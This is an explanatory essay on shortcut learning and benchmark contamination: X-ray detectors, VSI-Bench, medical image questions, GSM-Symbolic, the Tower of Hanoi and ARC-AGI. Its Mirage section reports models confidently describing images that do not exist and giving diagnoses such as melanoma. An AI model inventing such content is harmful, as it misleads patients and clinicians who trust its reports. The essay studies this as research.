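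To find the cues, they made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left/right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained another kind of network to repaint X-rays without COVID-19 so that they resembled X-rays with it, and vice versa. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed markers as well. The X-rays therefore contained both real signs of the disease and cues that were useless elsewhere, and a network could use either.

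Finally, they edited the suspected cues. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds.

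A test at a new hospital would have missed some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at other hospitals, so a detector could keep using these cues if they were related to infection there. Zech and colleagues note that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects tubes might score well at every hospital but miss patients who have not yet received treatment.

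DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, which goes slightly beyond their measurements. They showed that half of the performance did not carry over and that some of the rest could also come from shortcuts, but they did not show how much of it did.

Better data can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* built networks to detect one cue at a time and checked whether that cue alone could separate infected from uninfected patients. It found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain cues that the paper did not test for.

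The pneumonia and COVID-19 experiments are too old to show how much accuracy current medical models lose at a new hospital, but researchers still regard the problem as unsolved. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cited shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic had found few clinically usable models. More data does not necessarily help, according to the paper, which presents software that checks a dataset for such problems before training.

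### Answering questions about a room without seeing it

The X-ray networks used the wrong parts of an image. Models that answer written questions about images may not need the image at all, just as the object detector still found its targets when given a black image.

VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding with questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how many objects of some kind a room contains, how long an object is, or in what order several objects appear. Knowing more facts does not help much. Brown and colleagues found that without the video, models with larger language components scored hardly any better than models with smaller ones, but with the video they scored much better.

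The answers still follow patterns. More than half of the counting questions have an answer of three or less, so always answering "2" does well. In the questions about order, a clock comes fourth in all 50 correct sequences that include one. To test how easily a model would learn such patterns, Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 more questions from the same templates, using other rooms, and trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them.

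The extra training raised the model's VSI-Bench score from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. The gap between the two only grew from 10.8 to 12.4 points, so the model could make most of the gain without seeing the room. Brown and colleagues describe the original 25.9 as above chance, but it is lower than the 34.0 their own table gives for always choosing the most frequent answer.

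### The Test-set Stress-Test

An ordinary test without images shows how well one existing model can guess. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how well any model could learn to guess, and on which questions. They also wanted to catch patterns that exist only in the published test set, perhaps because of how its makers sampled or filtered the questions. Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, therefore trains a model on the test set itself.

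The researchers discard the images or videos and divide the questions into five parts. They train a language model on the questions and answers in four parts and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested on each part once. Every question thus gets an answer from a model that did not train on it, and the average accuracy estimates how much of the benchmark someone could solve from text alone.

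The method also gives each question x its own score,

s(x) = P(correct answer | text of x),

which is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer when x is in the part it did not train on. A high score indicates that the question is probably easy to guess. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, and needed about 20 minutes per benchmark on four graphics processors.

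They applied the test to VSI-Bench and three other benchmarks. CV-Bench has questions about counts, positions and distances in photographs, MMMU covers many academic subjects, and VideoMME tests understanding of videos.

| Accuracy from text alone | Before training | After training on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% | 33.3 points |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% | 31.4 points |
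| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% | 8.6 points |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% | 6.4 points |

The gains were largest on CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, whose makers generated questions from templates. In some CV-Bench questions, "keyboard" was the correct answer every time it was an option. People and language models wrote the questions for MMMU and VideoMME, so the patterns are less regular. A benchmark with a small gain may still be answerable without the image, because the gain excludes what the model could already answer from general knowledge. On MMMU, a larger language component improved scores more than turning on vision did.

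Brown and colleagues also used a random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, to see which clues its answers relied on. It got 61.4% of the VSI-Bench questions about size right, mostly by using the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers in the dataset average 90 cm long, with a standard deviation of only about 3 cm. Ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, so the average is of little use for estimating their size.

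The Stress-Test measures how vulnerable a benchmark is, so a high result does not show that existing models' published scores are inflated. A model can exploit the order in which clocks appear only if it has learned that order from similar questions. The experiment with 10,000 extra questions shows how little training a model may need to do this. Brown and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound because a stronger model might find more clues.

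### Removing the questions that are easy to guess

Benchmark makers can also use the scores s(x) to prune a test. Brown and colleagues removed a small batch of the most guessable questions from VSI-Bench, retrained the diagnostic model on the rest, recalculated every score and removed another batch. The scores must be recalculated because removing questions changes the patterns in those that remain, just as deleting contradictions containing "no" from SNLI would have created a new clue. The makers stop when no question scores above a chosen threshold or when they have removed as many as they are willing to lose.

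Pruning reduced VSI-Bench from 3,056 questions to 2,119. It removed 36.8% of the counting questions, the largest share of any type, and 26.2% of those about order. On the pruned version, the 10,000 extra training questions raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score from 31.3 to 48.7 with the video and from 20.3 to 32.0 without it. The gap between the scores with and without video grew from 11.0 to 16.6 points, so more of the improvement now depended on the video.

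The pruned test is better at isolating vision, but the model still gained 11.7 points without the video. Part of the drop in text-only scores also comes from the pruning procedure itself, because it removes questions that a text-only model answers well. If it removes questions about dishwashers because they are all about the same size, the test becomes less representative of the objects in a real home. Brown and colleagues mention rewriting or rebalancing questions as alternatives, but warn that this could introduce new patterns.

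### Is knowing the height of a refrigerator a shortcut?

One could object that a model that knows how tall refrigerators usually are has learned something true and useful. People also estimate the size of a room partly from the size of familiar objects, so it would be odd to penalise a model for knowing typical sizes.

Brown and colleagues, who define shortcuts by their effect on the task, reply that a question meant to measure visual understanding fails if a model can answer it without the image. By the same reasoning, asking whether a lamp or another object is closer to a desk is a poor test of vision if the correct answer is nearly always "lamp", even though lamps really do tend to stand on desks.

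This reply works if the score is meant to measure vision. That doesn't mean the model made a mistake or would fail in use. Prior knowledge is part of a robot's ability to estimate whether a refrigerator will fit through a door, so a test without typical refrigerators would underrate that ability. But the robot also has to detect when a refrigerator is unusually small. Questions about atypical objects would test this without penalising knowledge, because a model that relied on the usual height would answer incorrectly.

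The distinction is harder to draw in medicine. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a patient's fever and productive cough without interpreting the X-ray, which they call shortcut learning. But symptoms are legitimate evidence, and Zech and colleagues note that doctors need them as well as the X-ray to diagnose pneumonia. The model's diagnosis would be reasonable, but it would not show that the model can read an X-ray. A benchmark can be a fair measure of diagnosis even if many of its questions can be answered from the case description alone, but its score should not then be cited as a measure of image interpretation.

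### Medical questions without the images

Gu and colleagues tested how much large multimodal models depend on medical images. They used 743 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from *JAMA*, each combining a short case description with one or more images. They asked the models these questions with and without the images.

They then repeated the experiment on 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed the image was necessary. The text of these questions was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing among the five options would score 20%.

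| Accuracy with image / without image | NEJM | JAMA | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

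Most models lost little accuracy on JAMA when the images were removed, and clinicians judged that the text was usually enough to answer the questions. On the 175 questions, four of the five models scored well above chance without the image. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the right response when the image is missing.

To find the source of the clue, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options one by one with options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily from 37.7% to 20%, which is chance. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because a model that can see the image can easily rule out irrelevant options. GPT-5 had therefore been relying largely on the original set of options when it guessed without the image. It may have seen some of these published questions before, or the wrong options may have hinted at the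 right one. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Shuffling the options also lowered three models' scores without the image, but only by 7 to 11 questions out of 175.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They removed the images or videos from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. The medical benchmarks were generally the easiest to answer without images, including VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions that Gu and colleagues' clinicians had judged to depend on the image. Models can evidently guess the answers to some questions that clinicians agree require an image.

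The 70–80% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it does not subtract chance. On a four-option test, a model that scores 80% with the images would average 25% by guessing at random without them, which is 31% of its original accuracy.

The models rarely mentioned that anything was missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote a separate set of questions about absent images in 20 subject areas, and the models they tested confidently described details of the images more than 60% of the time. With instructions like those evaluators often add, most models described them 90–100% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent medical images, it often reported serious conditions, including melanoma and heart attacks. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a model could therefore return a diagnosis instead of an error message.

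GPT-5.1 scored lower when researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if an image were there. A test that uses the guessing prompt may therefore underestimate how much of a benchmark the model can solve from text. Asadi and colleagues think the two prompts may lead to different ways of reasoning, but the model may simply answer more cautiously when told to guess.

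Their most extreme result came from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions. They trained a small text-only model on the benchmark's public training questions, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it outscored every large multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying language model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training. The model had learned patterns that the training and test questions shared, as the models trained for VSI-Bench did.

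Some medical tests are harder to guess. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses online consultations from China and the images that patients sent. Adding the images raised leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, nearly doubling some of them. Without images, these models scored between 23.2 and 35.1, close to the best open model's 24.8, so much of their advantage would not have appeared in a text-only test. The few specialised medical models that accept images gained less than 6 points from them. Either they are poor at using images, or they were less able to combine them with the rest of the consultation.

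### Does a correct guess mean that the model ignored the image?

The radiologists who took the ReXVQA test scored lower than a model that had no X-rays, but that doesn't mean they hadn't looked at the X-rays. A low score alone doesn't show that a model ignored the images either.

The gap between scores with and without the image is also hard to interpret. Suppose that a model can answer a share v of the questions from the image and guesses the rest with the same accuracy, g, that it has without the image. Its accuracy with the image is then

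A = v + (1 − v)g,

and so

v = (A − g)/(1 − g).

For LLaVA-Video-7B on the original VSI-Bench, this gives about 15% before the extra training and 22% afterwards. On these assumptions, the model's use of the video improved by about half, although the gap grew by only 1.6 points. As a model gets better at guessing, fewer questions remain on which the video can improve its score. The calculation is only a rough guide, because questions that are easy to guess may also be easy to answer from the video. But it shows that a nearly constant gap does not prove that the model's use of the video failed to improve.

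Changing the image gives more direct evidence than removing it. Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues see the drop as a sign that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers, without properly combining image and text.

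The same numbers are strong evidence that GPT-5 did not ignore the images. If it had, it would have kept choosing the old answer 83.3% of the time and scored at most 16.7% on the altered questions. It scored 51.7%, so the new image must have changed its answer in at least 35% of cases. The remaining errors could come from relying on the text, remembering the original question or having difficulty with the new image. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some replacement images may have been harder to interpret.

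A model that responds to the image may still be using the wrong part of it, as when the COVID-19 detectors relied on the left/right markers. Replacing the whole image would not reveal this, because the new image may contain its own misleading marks. To find out, researchers have to change the suspected cue while leaving the signs of disease unchanged, and then do the reverse.

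## Altered arithmetic problems and longer logic puzzles

Changing one feature of a problem and leaving the rest alone is easier in arithmetic than in radiology, because the experimenter can calculate the new answer. Researchers have done this with GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problems require only basic arithmetic. One asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). By June 2024, the best language models scored over 95% on the benchmark.

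A score like that has at least three possible explanations. The model may work out each answer from the facts in the problem, which is what people usually mean by mathematical reasoning. It may have memorised the answers, since the test questions are public. Or it may have learned templates, which are the usual steps for each familiar type of problem. A model that has only memorised answers should fail on any new problem. One that uses templates should handle new numbers but fail when a familiar-looking problem needs different steps. A model that reasons should handle both, apart from occasional errors.

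### New problems of the same difficulty

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, to find out how much the models relied on remembered answers. People wrote the new problems without help from a language model, and the researchers initially kept them private.

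As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, a lower score would mean little if the new problems were harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked for the same mix of solution lengths as in GSM8K and discarded problems until the answers were similar in size to GSM8K's. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models too old to have trained on GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets.

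Some newer models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. Scores fell for the Phi and Mistral families at almost every size, and to a lesser extent for the Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores fell had learned more than a list of answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

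Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on. For each model, they calculated

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

over the tokens xᵢ of the GSM8K test questions, where c is the number of characters. Models with higher values tended to drop more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the test questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on synthetic solution steps, which may have passed on GSM8K's solutions without the questions. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K questions in training and showed hardly any drop. Leaked questions therefore seem to be only part of the explanation. Developers may also have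 collected training data that resembled GSM8K, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

Zhang and colleagues think strong models probably learn to solve such problems even if they have also seen some of the answers. Alternatively, the strongest models' scores may not have dropped because their developers removed the test questions from the training data more carefully. But Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model alone.

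### New numbers and irrelevant facts

A model could do well on GSM1k by applying templates, because many of the new problems probably have the same form as old ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 GSM8K test problems, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that changed the answer, and another set by adding a clause that did not affect it. The table shows results for four of the 25 models they tested.

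| Accuracy | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered most models' scores, and changing the numbers had the larger effect. But the scores fell far less than they would have if the models had only memorized answers, and GPT-4o's score hardly fell.

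The added clauses made the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute afterwards, so an hour costs $31. If the price falls further, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, the hour costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it down to $18. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, as one would expect from pattern matching, but acknowledge that a clause does not add exactly one step. A model that reasons but sometimes slips would also do worse on longer problems, so results on these versions do little to distinguish between the explanations.

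They also trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. It then did slightly better on other problems of that kind but worse on those with two extra clauses. This is some evidence that the failures aren't simply due to a lack of examples, although it comes from one small model.

The irrelevant clauses had the largest effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of these are slightly smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many similar problems in which such a remark meant subtracting. Showing the models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem, without the remark, didn't generally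 help.

The kiwi problem is somewhat unfair, because people don't usually mention the size of five kiwis for no reason, so a solver might suppose that Oliver threw them away. o1-preview's mistake on another problem is harder to excuse. The problem gives the current prices of school supplies that Liam buys, and also includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. When asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise from such results that language models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce steps from their training data.

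### Are the smaller drops real?

The evidence for a drop after changing only names and numbers is weaker than it first appeared. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 scores on altered problems differed from the score on the original 100, which they treated as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the original score is itself only an estimate. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% on 100 problems has a standard error of

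√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 3.2 points,

so its drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant on these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. A student who understands a problem, they say, should solve it whatever the people in it are called, so a true reasoner's success on a given problem should not vary by chance at all. This is a reasonable description of an ideal reasoner. It does not show that 100 original problems are enough to establish an average drop.

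Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models with a method that allows for the original and altered problems sharing templates. If P is the probability of a correct answer, their model is

log[P / (1 − P)] = a + bv + uⱼ,

where v is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, and uⱼ is the baseline ease of template j. The coefficient b then measures the effect of altering a problem. It was significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

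They also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. When they allowed for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic could not be responsible, because 98.9% of Gemma2-9B's written calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. But if a problem takes four calculations, those rates give a 95.7% chance of getting all four right on GSM8K and 93.4% on the altered problems. That difference of 2.3 points would be a noticeable part of the model's 7.9-point drop.

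The prompt also mattered. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats for the worked examples, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of an answer in words. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant in any of the four. But a test based on 100 original problems can easily miss a moderate drop, so these models may still have had one. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of 25 models did better on the originals, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because all 25 answered the same 100 original problems, which had smaller numbers than the altered ones.

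These objections do not apply to the problems with irrelevant clauses, where drops of 19 to 66 points in the table are much too large to be noise.

### Altered problems in 2026

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the experimenters had Opus write new ones, of which 945 were usable. At first they found nearly the same drop as in 2024. They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only the 117 problems that passed. On these, the models did at most 2 points worse than without the clause, and the difference was not statistically significant.

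The post concludes that the models had made reasonable guesses about ambiguous questions. This is plausible for many of the rejected clauses, such as one in which a later review changes three of a basketball player's shots from three-pointers to two-pointers. But the audit also rejected a remark about last month's sale price, which careful readers would ignore for the same reason they would ignore last year's prices in Liam's problem. A language model may be more likely to call a clause ambiguous if the clause confuses it, so an audit by a model could remove the clauses that mislead models. This is less of a worry because there was still no clear drop after a second, more lenient audit that kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, though human judges would be better still.

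The rerun is good evidence that strong models of early 2026 could ignore a plainly irrelevant fact in a grade-school problem. GPT-4o and o1-mini could already handle changed names and numbers in 2024, so there is now little reason to think that the best models solve such problems only by recalling answers or applying rigid templates. Those explanations may still be partly right for the small models of 2024. Grade-school arithmetic has become too easy to show the limits of the newer models' reasoning.

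### Four puzzles and a collapse

Several of the same Apple researchers then turned to puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models did worse, a possible sign of contamination. The researchers wanted tests that were less likely to be in the training data and whose difficulty they could control.

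In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary placement. Only one disc may move at a time, and it may not be placed on a smaller one. In the checkers puzzle, red and blue pieces in a row have to switch sides. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

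Most of the experiments used reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. A program checked each move, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than ordinary versions of the same models, but their accuracy also collapsed, at around eight or nine discs in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles neared that size, the models wrote less working, although they mostly had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

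Lawsen (2025) blamed the test instead in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote. The clearest error was in the river-crossing puzzle. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, but the original experiment included such cases and counted them as failures, so even a model that correctly recognised that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version, but point out that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, and that the first illegal move typically came around the fourth crossing.

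Lawsen also argued that the models understood the Tower of Hanoi but could not, or would not, write out such long solutions.

### The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi

To move n discs, one first moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disc to its destination, and then the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs take 1,023 moves. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes the puzzle with probability

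p^(2ⁿ − 1).

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of getting all 1,023 moves right is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. The table also uses Lawsen's estimate that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down a move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
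| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0% | 1.7% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0% | 0.03% | 44% |

A model that uses the right method but makes one mistake in a thousand moves will still fail most ten-disc puzzles. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so the score can collapse over a few sizes even if the accuracy of each move stays the same. The collapse alone therefore does not show whether a model lacks the method, makes mistakes while carrying it out, or runs out of room to write the answer.

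### Which of the three happened?

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, which can explain failures at 13 discs or more. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these sizes from the revised version. The limit cannot explain a failure at eight discs, where the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that models choose to stop early, and the reply cites a transcript in which one broke off to avoid making the answer too long. But the first error usually came early in the list, around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight discs and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. Stopping early leaves the list unfinished, which is different from making an illegal move near the beginning.

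Ignorance of the method does not explain the failures well either. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. Still, a model that can write down the method has it available in some form. Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, and it hardly helped, which also suggests that the models did not fail for lack of the method.

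They report the same result for the checkers puzzle, where models are less likely to have memorised a method. But the procedure they supplied for that puzzle was less helpful, because it involves trying possible moves and backing up from dead ends, so the model still has to search for the solution. Only the Tower of Hanoi procedure leads directly to the answer, so the checkers result is weak evidence that models cannot follow instructions.

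The remaining explanation is slips in execution, but their rate is not constant. A first error around move 50 suggests that about 2% of moves go wrong. At that rate, a model would complete a five-disc puzzle only 53% of the time (0.98³¹), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five discs. In some cases it also got past move 100 with ten discs but made its first error before move 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk, adding discs would not make the first error come earlier. Moves seem to become less reliable in larger puzzles, perhaps because the model has more discs to track or starts to take shortcuts in its working.

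Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the errors came from the randomness in how models normally choose tokens. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it collapsed at eight discs instead of nine. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but not slips, because a model's most probable next move can also be wrong.

### Shorter answers and solvable crossings

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of answer length with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each new request where the last one ended. No single answer came close to the output limit, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four discs. The copies seldom broke the rules, but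 they often moved discs back and forth without getting closer to the goal. An agent that loops like this has lost track of the plan, which is a different fault from occasionally making an illegal move.

The river-crossing results changed much more. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved those with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

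This makes sense because a boat for four can repeatedly take two complete pairs over and bring one back, without separating anyone from their agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but they all follow the same pattern. A boat for three cannot hold two pairs, so the solver has to split some of them up and check who is left with whom. The number of possible arrangements is also a poor guide to difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this number as 2^(2n+1) for n pairs, including unsafe arrangements. That is 2,048 for five pairs and more than 10⁶⁰ for 100, but the 100-pair puzzle was much easier for the model.

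Shojaee and colleagues were puzzled that Claude could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river crossing. They suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, the models' success depended partly on familiar solutions, much as the template explanation of GSM8K would predict. Nobody in this dispute tested this explanation by changing the training data. It is also unclear how well the explanation applies to Gemini, which is unlikely to have seen many written-out solutions for 100 pairs but could repeat a simple pattern.

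### With or without a program

Whether these failures show a missing capability depends on which capability the test is meant to measure. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately withheld programming tools. They compare this to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether they understand the method. But a student who writes a correct general procedure for the Tower of Hanoi has arguably shown more understanding than one who lists 1,023 moves. A test that forbids programs is also a poor way to find out whether a model can solve the puzzle with suitable tools.

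The puzzles are a fair test of whether a model can carry out a long procedure reliably by itself, and the models of 2025 often could not. This part of the original finding held up under criticism, and it matters for any task in which a model has to take many dependent steps and no program checks them. The broader claim about reasoning held up less well, because it rested partly on puzzles that had no solution and on a score that gave one mistake in a thousand moves the same mark as not knowing the procedure at all. None of these experiments included a model from 2026, so they do not show at what length, if any, the newest models would start to fail.

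## ARC-AGI, unintended rules and the effect of the harness

The Tower of Hanoi experiments left it unclear how much of the models' failure came from the puzzle and how much from having to solve it without tools. There is a similar dispute about ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right.

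Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how well it does what it has practised. The tasks therefore rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, the design was meant to stop systems from succeeding by memorising answers, since each task is unique, or by ordinary statistical learning, since a few examples are too little data.

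In 2020, the winner of the first formal competition scored about 20% with a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations. After the 2024 competition, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort.

### One task, two rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models solve such tasks with the rules the designers intended. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks in the same format, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside".

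In one task, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is the colour in the middle. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer, but its stated rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. The invented rows in the table show how the two rules can agree.

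| | Input | Middle colour | Second smallest of the rarest numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 3 7 3 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Example 2 | 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| First test | 1 4 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Second test | 4 9 6 | 9 | 6 |

Both rules fit the examples and solve the first test. They give different answers only on the second test, because its middle number is also the largest. Someone looking at a coloured picture would be unlikely to think of the rule about numbers, since the colours have no order.

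### Asking models for their rules

Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for a grid and a rule in words. They classified a rule as intended if it captured the designers' concept, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. Four people independently classified the same 192 rules, and each pair agreed on an average of 84.8% of them. The human results came from an earlier experiment in which people saw the grids as pictures.

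When o3 received the grids as text and could run Python programs, it got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. That share was about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

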